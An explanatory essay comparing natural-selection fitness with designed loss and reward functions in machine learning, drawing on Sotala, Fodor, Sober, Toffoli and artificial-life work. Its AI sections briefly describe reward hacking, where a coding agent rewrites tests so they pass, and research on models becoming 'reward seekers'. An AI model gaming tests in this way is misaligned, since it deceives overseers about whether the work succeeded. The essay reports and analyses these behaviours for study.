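# Fitness set by a long-run environment and fitness set by a designed loss function: do they differ in kind?

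## Two ways of deciding what survives

Natural selection changes a population when some members survive and reproduce better than others and pass on whatever made the difference. Training, in machine learning, repeatedly adjusts a program's internal numbers so that the program does better on a score that people have defined. Both processes run for many rounds and can produce something that looks planned in detail. Biologists call how well a type does in its surroundings its "fitness", while engineers call the training score a "loss" or a "reward". Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether fitness differs in kind from a loss or reward, and much reasoning about AI depends on the answer.

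### Natural selection and fitness

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea of natural selection in 1858. Any population would grow without limit if nothing checked it, but food shortages, predators and harsh winters allow only some individuals to breed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats Darwin's example of wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more offspring, which inherit their long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

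The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ from one another (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). These conditions serve well as a working account, but philosophers have since found exceptions showing that they are neither necessary nor sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two variants can leave the same average number of offspring, and one will still take over if it breeds twice as fast. A population can also meet all three conditions without its make-up changing, if selection holds several types in balance.

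Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not specify a mechanism of inheritance or require scarce resources. He gives the example of two bacterial strains in a flask with more broth than they can use. Natural selection occurs if the strains take different times to divide.

Some arithmetic shows how fast this works. Suppose the flask starts with 100 bacteria of strain A and 100 of strain B, and in each generation every A leaves 3 descendants and every B leaves 4.

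| Generation | Strain A | Strain B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 57% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 6,400 | 70% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 102,400 | 81% |
| 7 | 218,700 | 1,638,400 | 88% |

Strain A is becoming rare even though it has grown more than two-thousandfold. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the general rule that, for types that reproduce asexually, a type's expected share in the next generation is its present share times its own fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population. For strain B in the first generation, that is 0.5 × 4 / 3.5, or 57 per cent. Only the ratio between the two fitnesses matters for the shares. If a harsher broth lowered the fitnesses to 0.75 for A and 1 for B, A would shrink and B would stay the same size, but B's share would still rise through the same values.

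A type's fitness is usually defined as its *expected* reproductive success, the number of offspring it would leave on average. In *Fitness*, Ramsey and Pence explain why philosophers stopped defining it as the number of offspring a type actually leaves. Under that definition, "the fitter type leaves more offspring" would mean only that the type that leaves more offspring leaves more offspring, which explains nothing. The definition would also leave no room for luck. If somebody spills the flask and happens to lose most of strain B, B has fewer descendants than A but still divides as fast as before, and biologists attribute the change to chance, or "drift". Actual outcomes can differ greatly from the expected one. Smith and colleagues cite a result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane for a new mutation whose bearers average 1 + *s* offspring in a population where everyone else averages 1. When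 *s* is small, the mutation has a chance of roughly 2*s* of escaping early extinction, so a mutation with a one per cent advantage vanishes about 98 times in 100.

Fitness is also relative to an environment. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules multiply in a test tube with the help of a copying enzyme. When the mixture contained a chemical that interfered with copying, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter in one mixture and no fitter in the other, so a fitness with no environment attached to it is an incomplete statement. (Biologists have further measures for success over the long run, which need not agree with a count over one generation.)

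*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an individual's success in passing on its genes, counting both its own offspring and the help it gives to others who carry the same genes. A worker ant, for example, typically leaves no offspring, but she helps to raise sisters who carry many of her genes. Writers on AI usually mean inclusive genetic fitness when they discuss what evolution selected humans for. But the individual is not always the right unit for measuring fitness. Lewontin mentions genes in the house mouse that end up in more than their fair share of successful sperm, although mice with two copies die or are sterile. Selection among sperm makes such a gene more common, while selection among mice makes it less common.

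### Designed objectives

A *designed objective* is any score that people write and use to decide what to keep or change, such as a cattle breeder's index of milk yield and health. In AI, the two most important are the loss function and the reward function.

Suppose a wildlife charity wants a program that names the animals in photographs from its forest cameras. The usual tool is a neural network, a long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It uses the pixels of a photograph to calculate a probability for each animal on a list. People label thousands of photographs by hand, and a *loss function* scores the network's errors on them. A common loss function is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the right label. If the photograph shows a fox and the network gave "fox" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.9 it is 0.11, and at 1 it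 is zero.

*Gradient descent* is the method for making the loss small. For every weight, the computer works out how steeply the average loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually with a fresh handful of photographs at each step. Unlike selection in the flask, which changes the mix of two strains, gradient descent alters the weights of a single network.

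Counting mistakes would match the charity's aim more naturally than a loss based on logarithms, but a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so there would be no slope to follow. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, treats this as the normal situation in machine learning. Engineers care about performance on test examples, but they reduce a different function in the hope that performance will improve too. The loss on the available photographs also differs from the loss on photographs in general. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, plots the average loss on a limited set of training examples beside the loss over the whole population they represent, and the two curves reach their lowest points in different places.

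The *target* is what the designers want, whether or not they can measure it. Here it is the right names for the animals that walk past the cameras next year. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that they use in place of the target. The loss is a proxy for accuracy on the test photographs, which is itself a proxy for accuracy next year. A proxy can improve without the target improving. If nearly all the training photographs of wolves have snow in them, a network can reach a very low loss by treating snow as the mark of a wolf, and it will then name the animals wrongly in July.

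*Reinforcement learning* needs no labelled answers. An agent acts, a *reward function* scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward is equivalent to a loss with its sign reversed, so training increases it. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) presents a very simple agent, a digital creature with two neurons for eyes and two that move its flippers. Three numbers determine its behaviour: the strength of the connections on the same side of its body, the strength of those that cross over, and how fast it swims in the dark. Before each trial, the program changes the numbers slightly at random. If the trial goes better than earlier ones, the numbers shift in the direction of that change. The stated aim is to make the creature "love the light", and the score is the average amount of light it meets over 100 trials. Here too the proxy can differ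 from the target, at least on a single trial, because a creature that started in the light and never moved would score as well as one that found its way there.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next fragment of text, with a loss much like the classifier's, and then practise tasks for reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The reward can be as simple as in the recipe that Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner* teaches, where a correct answer to a problem in mathematics, code or logic earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. The model makes 16 to 64 attempts at a problem, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the spread (the standard deviation). If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, each right one counts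 for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6, and the program adjusts the model's weights accordingly. Reinforcement learning used to be a finishing touch, but Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes it running across roughly a million environments and, on balance, now taking more computing power than the initial training on text. An "environment" here is a set task with a scoring rule attached, unlike the physical surroundings in which organisms evolve.

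Again, the score matters mainly as a means to something else. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that people care about the standard test problems of reinforcement learning only because of an unspoken promise that success on them will carry over to some other problem. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A common example is a coding agent that is rewarded when a set of tests passes and rewrites the tests so that they pass.

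### Why the comparison matters for AI

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do, and keep doing, what their designers intend. Nobody can yet reliably predict a system's future conduct from its weights, so researchers often ask what its training would have favoured, a way of reasoning familiar to biologists. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning should "select for" reasoning about reward, rather than behaviour that earns high reward without such reasoning. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats competing training recipes as a population, using a standard model from genetics in which each generation draws its parents in proportion to their fitness. Conversely, in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) use mathematics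 from computer science to analyse selection as a learning process, and test the results on populations of bacteria.

The best-known analogy is that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, yet humans invented contraception, so a system trained for one thing may end up pursuing another. Such an argument is only as strong as the similarity it relies on, and different arguments rely on different similarities. Something like Lewontin's conditions is nearly enough to conclude that behaviour which earns more reward will become more common. But the conclusion that a trained system will depart from its objective because humans departed from theirs requires that there was something in evolution for humans to depart from, and that it resembles a loss or a reward closely enough.

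A general account of what training selects for can also fail in a particular case. A study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI found signs that reinforcement learning can produce "reward seekers", models that come to care about whatever gives them reward rather than about the intended task. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. One attempt on one model does not overturn the original finding, but it suggests that the details of the training matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, observes that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion of why some traits become more common in training, and proposes a way to measure the selection pressures instead.

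### What "differ in kind" could mean

Three separate questions tend to hide behind the phrase.

One question, about *source*, is whether anybody sets the criterion. Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it with the work of breeders, who choose which pigeons or cattle will reproduce. An engineer likewise chooses a loss function, and could have chosen another. The flask is a less clear case. Whoever filled it picked the broth, and strain B does better in that broth, but picking a broth is not obviously the same as picking a winner. With wolves in a forest, nobody even picked the environment.

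Another question, about *form*, is whether there is one function, fixed in advance. The charity can write down its loss before training starts and use it to compare any two networks, even ones that never interact. The figures 3 and 4 seem to allow the same kind of comparison between the bacteria, as long as the broth stays the same. But in some populations each type spreads only while it is the rarer one, so its fitness changes as it spreads. Ramsey and Pence also report a long dispute over whether any single definition of fitness can work for all environments. Designed scores can change too, since engineers sometimes revise a reward partway through training.

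The last is about *correctness*, or whether the score can be wrong about something. The network mistook snow for wolves, so its low loss was misleading about whether it did what the charity wanted. A biologist can also get fitness wrong by miscounting the bacteria, but that is an error in measuring the score. The question is whether strain B's fitness, measured perfectly, could still misrepresent something else, and what that would be.

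Whether someone sets the standard, whether it stays fixed, and whether it can be mistaken are separate questions. A breeder who changes the selection index every spring sets the criterion but does not keep it fixed. A soap film stretched across a wire frame settles into a shape whose area no slight change could reduce, so it minimises one fixed function, though nobody chose that function and there is nothing for it to be wrong about. Someone who shows that nobody sets the standard in a forest must still argue separately that the standard shifts, or that it cannot be mistaken.

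## The view that fitness is a record of selection and not a target

The argument from contraception to misaligned AI assumes that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness. Kaj Sotala objects to that assumption in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He argues that selection favours particular traits at particular times, and that biologists calculate fitness to express how strongly it favours them.

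### Shifting criteria and constant bookkeeping

Thick fur helps an animal in a cold region and becomes a burden if the climate warms. Most peppered moths in England were once light, because birds had trouble seeing them. When factory soot blackened the cities, dark moths became harder to see and grew common, and when the air cleared, the light ones came back. Anyone describing what selection was optimising in these moths would have to change the description from lightness to darkness and then back to lightness.

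A population can also alter the criterion by its own success. Sotala borrows from a textbook the case of a bush that evolves a trunk. Its shade weakens the neighbouring bushes, it takes their water and nutrients, and trees spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and pay for trunks as well, so each bears less fruit than the bushes did. (Some bacteria go round in a circle, gaining and losing a toxin and its antidote.)

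Biologists can describe all the moths' changes of colour by saying that the average fitness of the population went up. Sotala discusses the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which implies, among other things, that selection raises average fitness as long as conditions stay the same. But each change in the air first lowered the average, and although fitness was calculated the same way throughout, a rise in it meant lighter moths in one period and darker moths in another.

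### Breeding a hundred moths

Sotala makes the point with an imaginary breeder who likes light moths. One gene controls colour and has two versions, or alleles, light and dark. Every moth carries two copies. The breeder has 100 moths, and 60 per cent of the gene copies are light. He breeds all the moths with two light copies, 75 per cent of those with one of each, and 50 per cent of those with two dark copies. The moths he chooses with dark copies look light enough to him, perhaps because other things affect colour too. Each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each carrying one copy of the gene.

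| Copies carried | Moths | Chosen to breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele now makes up 5,400 of 8,000 copies, or 67.5 per cent. It began with 120 copies, so its fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45. The dark allele went from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The average over all 200 original copies is 40. The rule for the bacteria in the flask gives the same share for the light allele, 0.6 × 45 / 40 = 0.675. If the survivors mate at random and the breeder applies the same rule again, the average rises to about 41.9.

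The breeder is choosing light moths, and the two fitnesses measure how far his choices favour one allele over the other. So it would be odd to say he is "optimising for fitness", even though the moths' fitness is going up.

Suppose a second breeder starts with the same 100 moths but prefers dark ones and reverses the percentages. She breeds from 70 moths. The dark allele has a fitness of 42.5 and the light allele 30, so the dark share rises from 40 per cent to nearly 49. Average fitness in her shed starts at 35 and rises as the moths get darker. Since it rises in both sheds, it cannot be either breeder's goal. Sotala adds that the equations would be the same if birds did the choosing.

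Kimbrough (1980), in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*, had reached much the same view by comparing biologists' definitions. Biologists have defined fitness by actual survivors, expected offspring, the chance of having any descendants in the distant future, or inclusive fitness. Kimbrough argues that all of these measure the intensity of selection, so he can state the basic theory without the word "fitness". In his version, selection occurs when distinct genes reproduce at different rates for reasons other than chance, and it changes the make-up of the population unless something counterbalances it. He adds that this has happened often and has produced most species.

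It is hard to do the same for gradient descent, because the loss is part of the rule for changing the weights. The computer has to calculate the slope of the loss before it can change a weight, whereas the birds had eaten the conspicuous moths long before any biologist calculated the moths' fitness. This contrast is the best evidence for Sotala's position.

Some philosophers go further and deny that selection is a force at all. Walsh, Lewens and Ariew argue in *The Trials of Life* (2002) that explanations by selection appeal to the statistical structure of a population, not to causes acting on its members. In *Four Pillars*, Walsh, Ariew and Matthen credit Darwin with seeing that births, deaths and inheritance, in aggregate, are enough to explain the fit and diversity of living things. Sotala does not need to go this far. He can accept that sharp-eyed birds caused the moths to change colour,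 as long as the birds were not aiming at fitness.

One commenter on Sotala's post, leogao, accepts most of the biology but thinks the argument fails when it moves from a breeder to birds. A breeder could choose "light" or "dark" at random and then arrange which moths mate, so that the chosen colour determines fitness. In the wild, chance sets the environment instead, and the colour follows from whatever helps moths survive. So leogao thinks survival and reproduction describe what the process optimises better than a colour that keeps changing.

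Fitness is a better description than a list of the moths' past colours because it lets us predict what will happen when the trees turn black. But a general description can be good without naming a target. "Downhill" describes a river's course better than a list of its bends, though the river has no goal. The objection is a bigger problem for Sotala's alternative to fitness, that the moths "were optimized for having dark color", because if the environment aims at nothing, it does not aim at dark moths either.

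### What Sotala concludes about AI

Sotala thinks that evolution gave humans many separate desires, including desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and that people still have these desires. Contraception is a poor example of a break with the past, because people limited their families long before it existed. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide, and evidence that foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer than farmers, who can put children to work. On this account, modern families are small because people with the same old mixture of desires now live in new circumstances.

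An engineer who trains a network to classify pictures, by contrast, rewards correct classification throughout training. Sotala infers that a constant criterion should shape an AI system more reliably than evolution's shifting criteria shaped humans. He calls this weak evidence and says other arguments bear on AI more directly than evolutionary analogies do.

Leogao replies that the usual worry never required the criterion to stay constant, and that a changing environment has a counterpart in training where an agent's opponents keep improving. The worry is that drives persist while their consequences change, so that drives that once led reliably to surviving children now lead to fewer of them. Sotala agrees that a system trained to do something in one setting may not achieve the intended result in another. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect an AI system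 to depart from its goal beyond recognition. This distinction seems fair, because if humans had no single goal to depart from, we cannot use their history to predict how large a departure to expect.

A constant criterion is also not enough to support Sotala's inference. The wildlife charity's loss function never changed during training, but its network could still mistake snow for wolves, because keeping a criterion constant does not separate two things that always satisfy it together.

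### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that traits which always occur together were a problem for the whole theory of natural selection. His essay in the London Review of Books in October 2007 starts from an example by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. A dome resting on arches has roughly triangular spaces, which they called spandrels, where the arches meet. Artists decorated the spandrels so beautifully that a visitor might suppose the arches were there to make room for them. Because the arches and spandrels occur together, the shape of the building doesn't show which of them it was designed for. The architect's intention settles the question, since he wanted the arches to hold up the dome.

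Breeders have intentions too. In an experiment lasting some forty years, researchers bred silver foxes for tameness, and the foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white. Anyone could ask the researchers which trait they were selecting for. Nobody bred polar bears, so there is no one to ask whether they were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. In the Arctic, the white bears are exactly the ones that match. Only some other environment, such as one with orange ground, would separate the two traits, and the bears never lived in one. "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens," Fodor wrote in reply to his critics, and on his view a mindless process cannot take account of what would have happened on orange ground.

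If he is right, the problem extends well beyond fitness. Biologists could no longer say that selection favoured dark colour in moths rather than some other trait that always accompanied it.

### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, had drawn the distinction that most of Fodor's critics relied on. *Selection of* a trait occurs when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. *Selection for* a trait occurs when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, there has been selection of both pumping and thumping, but selection for pumping only.

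Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, illustrates this with a child's toy that holds large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones above a series of discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When the toy is shaken, only the green balls reach the bottom. Colour and size coincide perfectly in the balls. No part of the toy represents size, but it still sorts by size rather than colour, because only size affects whether a ball fits through a hole.

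Fodor had conceded something like this for a similar device, because its mechanism could not let the wrong shape through. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, asks why nature should not have mechanisms that settle the matter the same way.

In a letter to the London Review of Books, *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, Simon Blackburn (2007) points out that the proteins in eyes add a little weight to an animal. If the weight had been the advantage, flatfish might as well have had eyes on their undersides. In another letter, Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher imagine that all the paler bears happened to be born on a Thursday. There would have been no selection for Thursday births, because the day of birth did not help a bear hunt.

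Tim Lewens proposes dyeing polar bears green as a test. If they do just as well, that is evidence that white fur spread only because it was correlated with something else, such as warmth.

Fodor answered that his critics had mistaken his question for one about how scientists could find out which trait mattered. Scientists can run experiments, such as dyeing bears, which selection cannot do. In an update to *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini grant that there is a fact about which trait causes success. They deny that the theory of natural selection can specify what distinguishes that trait from those that always occur with it because, they argue, selection responds only to correlations, and traits that always occur together are equally correlated with success.

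This misdescribes how a bear's colour affects its hunting. A seal dives because it sees a dark bear against the snow, not because it responds to a correlation between colour and breeding success. The bear's birthday has no effect on the seal, even if it coincides perfectly with colour. This difference exists whether or not anyone runs an experiment to reveal it.

They also object that if "selection for whiteness" just means that whiteness causes reproductive success, as Sober defines it, then selection can't explain that success. The objection would work if biologists used selection to explain why whiteness helped, but they use it to explain why bears are white now. Pale bears caught more seals, left more cubs, and passed on their colour. Kimbrough gives a similar answer to the old complaint that the theory is true by definition. It may be true by definition that selection changes a population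 unless something counterbalances it, but the claim that selection has produced most species is not.

Fodor also argued that without a mind to choose, there would have to be laws about which traits selection favours, and that there are none, because what helps one creature harms another. Sober's counterexample is a model by the geneticist R. A. Fisher. In a population of 75 males and 25 females that mate at random and have 100 offspring, the average female has 4 offspring and the average male 1.33, because every offspring has one mother and one father. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. The model covers populations that have never existed as well as those that have, and it doesn't depend on any mind preferring daughters.

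### What a breeder's intention adds

Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, takes the breeder's mind out of Darwin's comparison between breeding and natural selection. He restates natural selection without the words "selection" or "fitness", and treats a breeder as another environment, where a person rather than a predator does the culling. Breeders also cause changes they never intended, as the foxes' ears show, and sometimes select without realising it.

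Nature can select for a cause of success without representing it, but an intention, unlike a cause, can determine what counts as success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that what Sober's toy sorts for depends on its user, since a cook sieving flour wants the smallest particles and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that somebody has to stipulate whether reaching the bottom counts as winning, but replies that the toy sorts by size either way. He says natural selection involves no such choice, because it favours traits that enhance survival and reproduction. On Sotala's view, this determines what biologists count but doesn't imply that anything wants the count to be high.

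Lewens accepts that polar bears were selected both for being white and for matching the snow, since a bear matches the snow by being white. Coyne and Kitcher think nobody has to choose between the two descriptions. But suppose one breeder wants white bears and another wants bears that are hard to see. While there is snow, they choose the same cubs every year and end up with identical herds. When the snow melts, the first breeder still has what she wanted and the second does not, even though their herds have the same history. Wild bears have no breeder whose goal they could meet or miss, so the only question is how well they will do on bare rock.

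When a network is trained, this kind of intention lies outside the selection process. Harnad discusses an animal rewarded for choosing a green triangle, which may have learned to choose green things or triangles, and only further tests will reveal which. Similarly, the charity's loss function gives the same low score to a network that recognises snow as to one that recognises wolves, just as selection in the Arctic did not separate being white from being well hidden. But the charity wanted a network that recognises wolves, so learning to recognise snow instead is a mistake.

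## The view that a written objective leaves out what makes an environment productive

Engineers have tried to use evolution as a design tool since the 1970s, when the computer scientist John Holland developed the *genetic algorithm*. An engineer writes candidate designs, such as the dimensions of an aircraft, as strings of symbols, and a formula called the "fitness function" gives each string a score. The program makes more copies of the strings that score well, changes some symbols at random, often mixes parts of two strings, and repeats this for many generations. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) point out in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* that fitness in nature is implicit, while most genetic algorithms make it explicit, much like a reward or a loss.

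Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, asks why these algorithms had played only a modest part in engineering after thirty years. He answers that a written objective removes the conditions that make evolution so inventive in the wild.

### Cheetahs and cameras

Natural selection required only that some of the cheetah's ancestors do better than others, and they might have managed that through stealth or a different metabolism instead of speed. We can say the cheetah was designed "for speed" only because we know how it turned out. A breeder who insists on speed from the start rules out every other solution, and may not get a beautiful design at all. Toffoli calls it a statistical fallacy to expect evolution to repeat on demand what it achieved when any kind of success would do. Similarly, the fact that somebody wins the lottery most weeks is no reason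 to expect a particular ticket to win.

(Toffoli also describes "long-term inclusive fitness" as evolution's genuine objective function, which Sotala would reject. The argument about cheetahs doesn't depend on it. It needs only the fact that there are many more ways to leave descendants than there are ways to run very fast.)

Toffoli also argues that writing a useful score requires knowledge that a genetic algorithm was supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose an engineer wants a genetic algorithm to design a film camera from assorted materials. If the score is simply 1 for anything that takes photographs and 0 for anything else, nearly every early candidate will score 0, and the program will have no basis for selecting the promising ones. So the engineer has to reward intermediate steps, such as a lens or a light-tight case, in a suitable order, without rewarding objects that only look like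 cameras. To write such a score, the engineer must already know a good deal about how to build a camera.

Rewarding intermediate steps can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a design consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one combination works. With an all-or-nothing score, the program may have to try all 1,048,576 combinations. If the score instead counts the correct choices, the program can change one choice at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and finish after 20 trials at most. But nobody could write the second score without knowing all 20 answers. Most real problems fall between these extremes. Toffoli accepts that a single part, such as a lens, can evolve quickly from a simple description of what it should do.

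Machine learning has since shown that a written objective can contain much less of the solution than Toffoli supposed. The wildlife charity's loss function depends on labels for photographs and includes no description of how to tell a fox from a badger, yet gradient descent still finds weights that can do it. His point about intermediate steps holds up better. When a language model makes 16 attempts at a problem and all fail, every score equals the group's average, so the training program has nothing to adjust. Reinforcement learning works on such problems largely because the model has already trained on human writing, which makes some early successes likely, so people still supply much of the knowledge through that text rather than through the score.

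### The race for light

An engineer's contract fixes the target, so the scoring rule usually stays fixed too. Toffoli argues that natural evolution also achieves little under fixed conditions. A typical species lasts a few million years and hardly changes in appearance during that time.

Changes in climate or geology do little to sustain fast evolution. Species make small adjustments to slow changes and die out when changes are sudden. Changes at an intermediate rate would produce fast evolution, but they rarely continue in one direction for long. If they go back and forth at random, most of the progress cancels out. After 100 equal steps, each as likely to go one way as the other, a population is typically only about 10 steps from where it started.

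Competition within a population avoids this problem. Sotala used trees to show that what selection favours can shift, and Toffoli uses a similar case to explain how evolution can be fast. A tree that outgrows its neighbours catches more light and leaves more offspring. The next generation is therefore taller, and a tree has to be taller still to have the same advantage. Because the other trees set the height needed, that height can't rise faster than trees can evolve. Other evolutionary races slow themselves down. If crabs become too good at crushing oysters, for example, oysters grow scarce and strong claws bring in less food. Toffoli suggests that such races may cause most evolutionary change.

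Fast evolution is not necessarily useful to anyone, though. Sotala's trees bore less fruit than the bushes they replaced, so a farmer who wanted fruit would have done better with a fixed target. Toffoli accepts this. Customers pay a design studio for a product that matches their stated needs, and evolution in the wild does not offer that.

### Selection from outside and from inside

Tim Taylor, an artificial life researcher, defines this contrast more precisely. In *extrinsic selection*, a score defined outside the population determines which individuals reproduce. In *intrinsic selection*, individuals compete for a limited resource they need to reproduce, and each one's success depends on what the others are like.

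Letting competitors evolve together does not by itself make selection intrinsic. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* describes an experiment in which Danny Hillis evolved programs for sorting numbers alongside the lists of numbers that tested them. The programs scored points for sorting the lists correctly, and the lists for defeating the programs. This produced better and faster programs than a fixed set of tests did. But Hillis had set the rules of the contest, and neither side could evolve different ones.

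Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, later divided evolution into three processes: turning genes into a working individual, determining which individuals reproduce, and copying their genes with variations. Each process can be extrinsic or intrinsic. The table shows how this applies to a standard genetic algorithm, the digital worlds Avida and Tierra, and wild animals.

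| System | What turns genes into behaviour | What determines who reproduces | What copies the genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | The engineer's code | A written score | The engineer's code |
| Avida | A built-in processor | Competition for space, plus rewards for set tasks | The evolving program |
| Tierra | A built-in processor | Competition for memory and processor time | The evolving program |
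| Wild animals | The animal's own development | Survival and breeding among other organisms | The animal's own cells |

### What evolved in Tierra and Avida

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explains that he started it with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The program measured its own length, reserved a block of memory of that size, and filled the block one instruction at a time. All the programs took turns on the processor. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Mistakes in copying supplied the variation. No formula ranked the programs, and a program became common if it copied itself quickly and avoided deletion.

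Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. One kind arose when a change to a single bit made a marker in the middle of a program look like the marker for its end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much, so its offspring lacked the copying procedure. But programs in Tierra could run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, and the short program used the copying procedure of a longer one nearby.

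Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted these parasites, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that overcame the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor and used it to make more hyper-parasites, which drove the parasites extinct. Among the close relatives that remained, some programs evolved that could copy themselves only in groups, and cheats later invaded those groups.

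Ray thought selection by preset criteria could never be as creative as natural selection, because organisms under it are not free to "invent their own fitness functions". The 45-instruction parasite is good evidence for his view. It leaves no copies when alone in the memory but thrives among longer programs, so nobody could have scored it correctly by examining it in isolation.

Ray hoped eventually to produce something like the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major groups of animals appeared, and he admitted that Tierra, his first step, fell far short. Taylor judges that what evolved in Tierra was mostly "more-of-the-same", such as shorter code or another way to exploit a neighbour. He adds that parasites appeared because Ray's rules and first program made them very easy to evolve. No program in Tierra could evolve a way to sense or affect its surroundings that the system didn't already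 allow, whereas animals evolved hearing, flight and bodies made of many cells.

Chris Adami and colleagues based Avida on Tierra, but gave each program a square on a grid, where it competes with its neighbours for space. They also added a score called "merit", which depends on how well a program performs various computations. *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, 2015) describes two pressures on programs in Avida. They have to copy themselves efficiently, and those that solve the set problems run faster, so they get more chances to copy.

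Avida produced a different kind of novelty. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) cites a study in which complex behaviours evolved from simpler ones. That fits Toffoli's argument about cameras, since Avida can award merit for simpler computations on the way to harder ones. However, programs in Avida can't normally read their neighbours' code, so Tierra's parasites can't arise there.

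Soros and Stanley concluded in 2014 that no artificial world had matched the inventiveness of nature. Removing the written score is not enough to match it, since Tierra had no such score and still fell short. Taylor thinks the materials matter too. A physical part has mechanical, chemical and electrical properties, so a structure that spread because of one property can turn out to be useful for another. A computer instruction usually has far fewer properties for evolution to exploit.

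### Robots that have to survive and work

Robots sent to mine the seabed need to keep operating without supervision, but they also need to mine. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, tried to achieve both by using the environment for one stage of selection and a written score for the other.

Haasdijk and colleagues began with mEDEA, an algorithm for robots in unknown surroundings that Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues presented in *Environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation in a population of autonomous robotic agents*. Each robot broadcasts its "genome", the settings of the small neural network that steers it, to nearby robots. In the version Haasdijk and colleagues used, a robot stops after about 2,000 time steps and becomes an "egg", which collects genomes from passing robots.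 It then chooses one at random, alters it slightly and sets off again. Nobody scores the robots, but those that travel further reach more eggs, so the population evolves to move around.

The team then put 100 robots in a simulated arena with 300 scattered red and green pucks, and made each egg favour genomes from robots that had collected more pucks. To reproduce, a genome had to reach an egg and then beat the others there. Over 64 runs, the robots learned to collect far more pucks than robots without the task, and they spread their genomes just as well. This was an easy test, because robots have to move around to find both pucks and eggs.

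Haasdijk "poisoned" the pucks, so that each one a robot collected took away a fixed percentage of its remaining life. At the highest setting, 50 per cent, a robot with 1,000 time steps left would have only 125 after collecting three pucks in quick succession. Robots without the task learned to avoid the pucks, but robots with the task kept collecting them, and their collection rate during active life barely changed up to a poison level of 20 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, they collected more than the robots without the task did when pucks were harmless.

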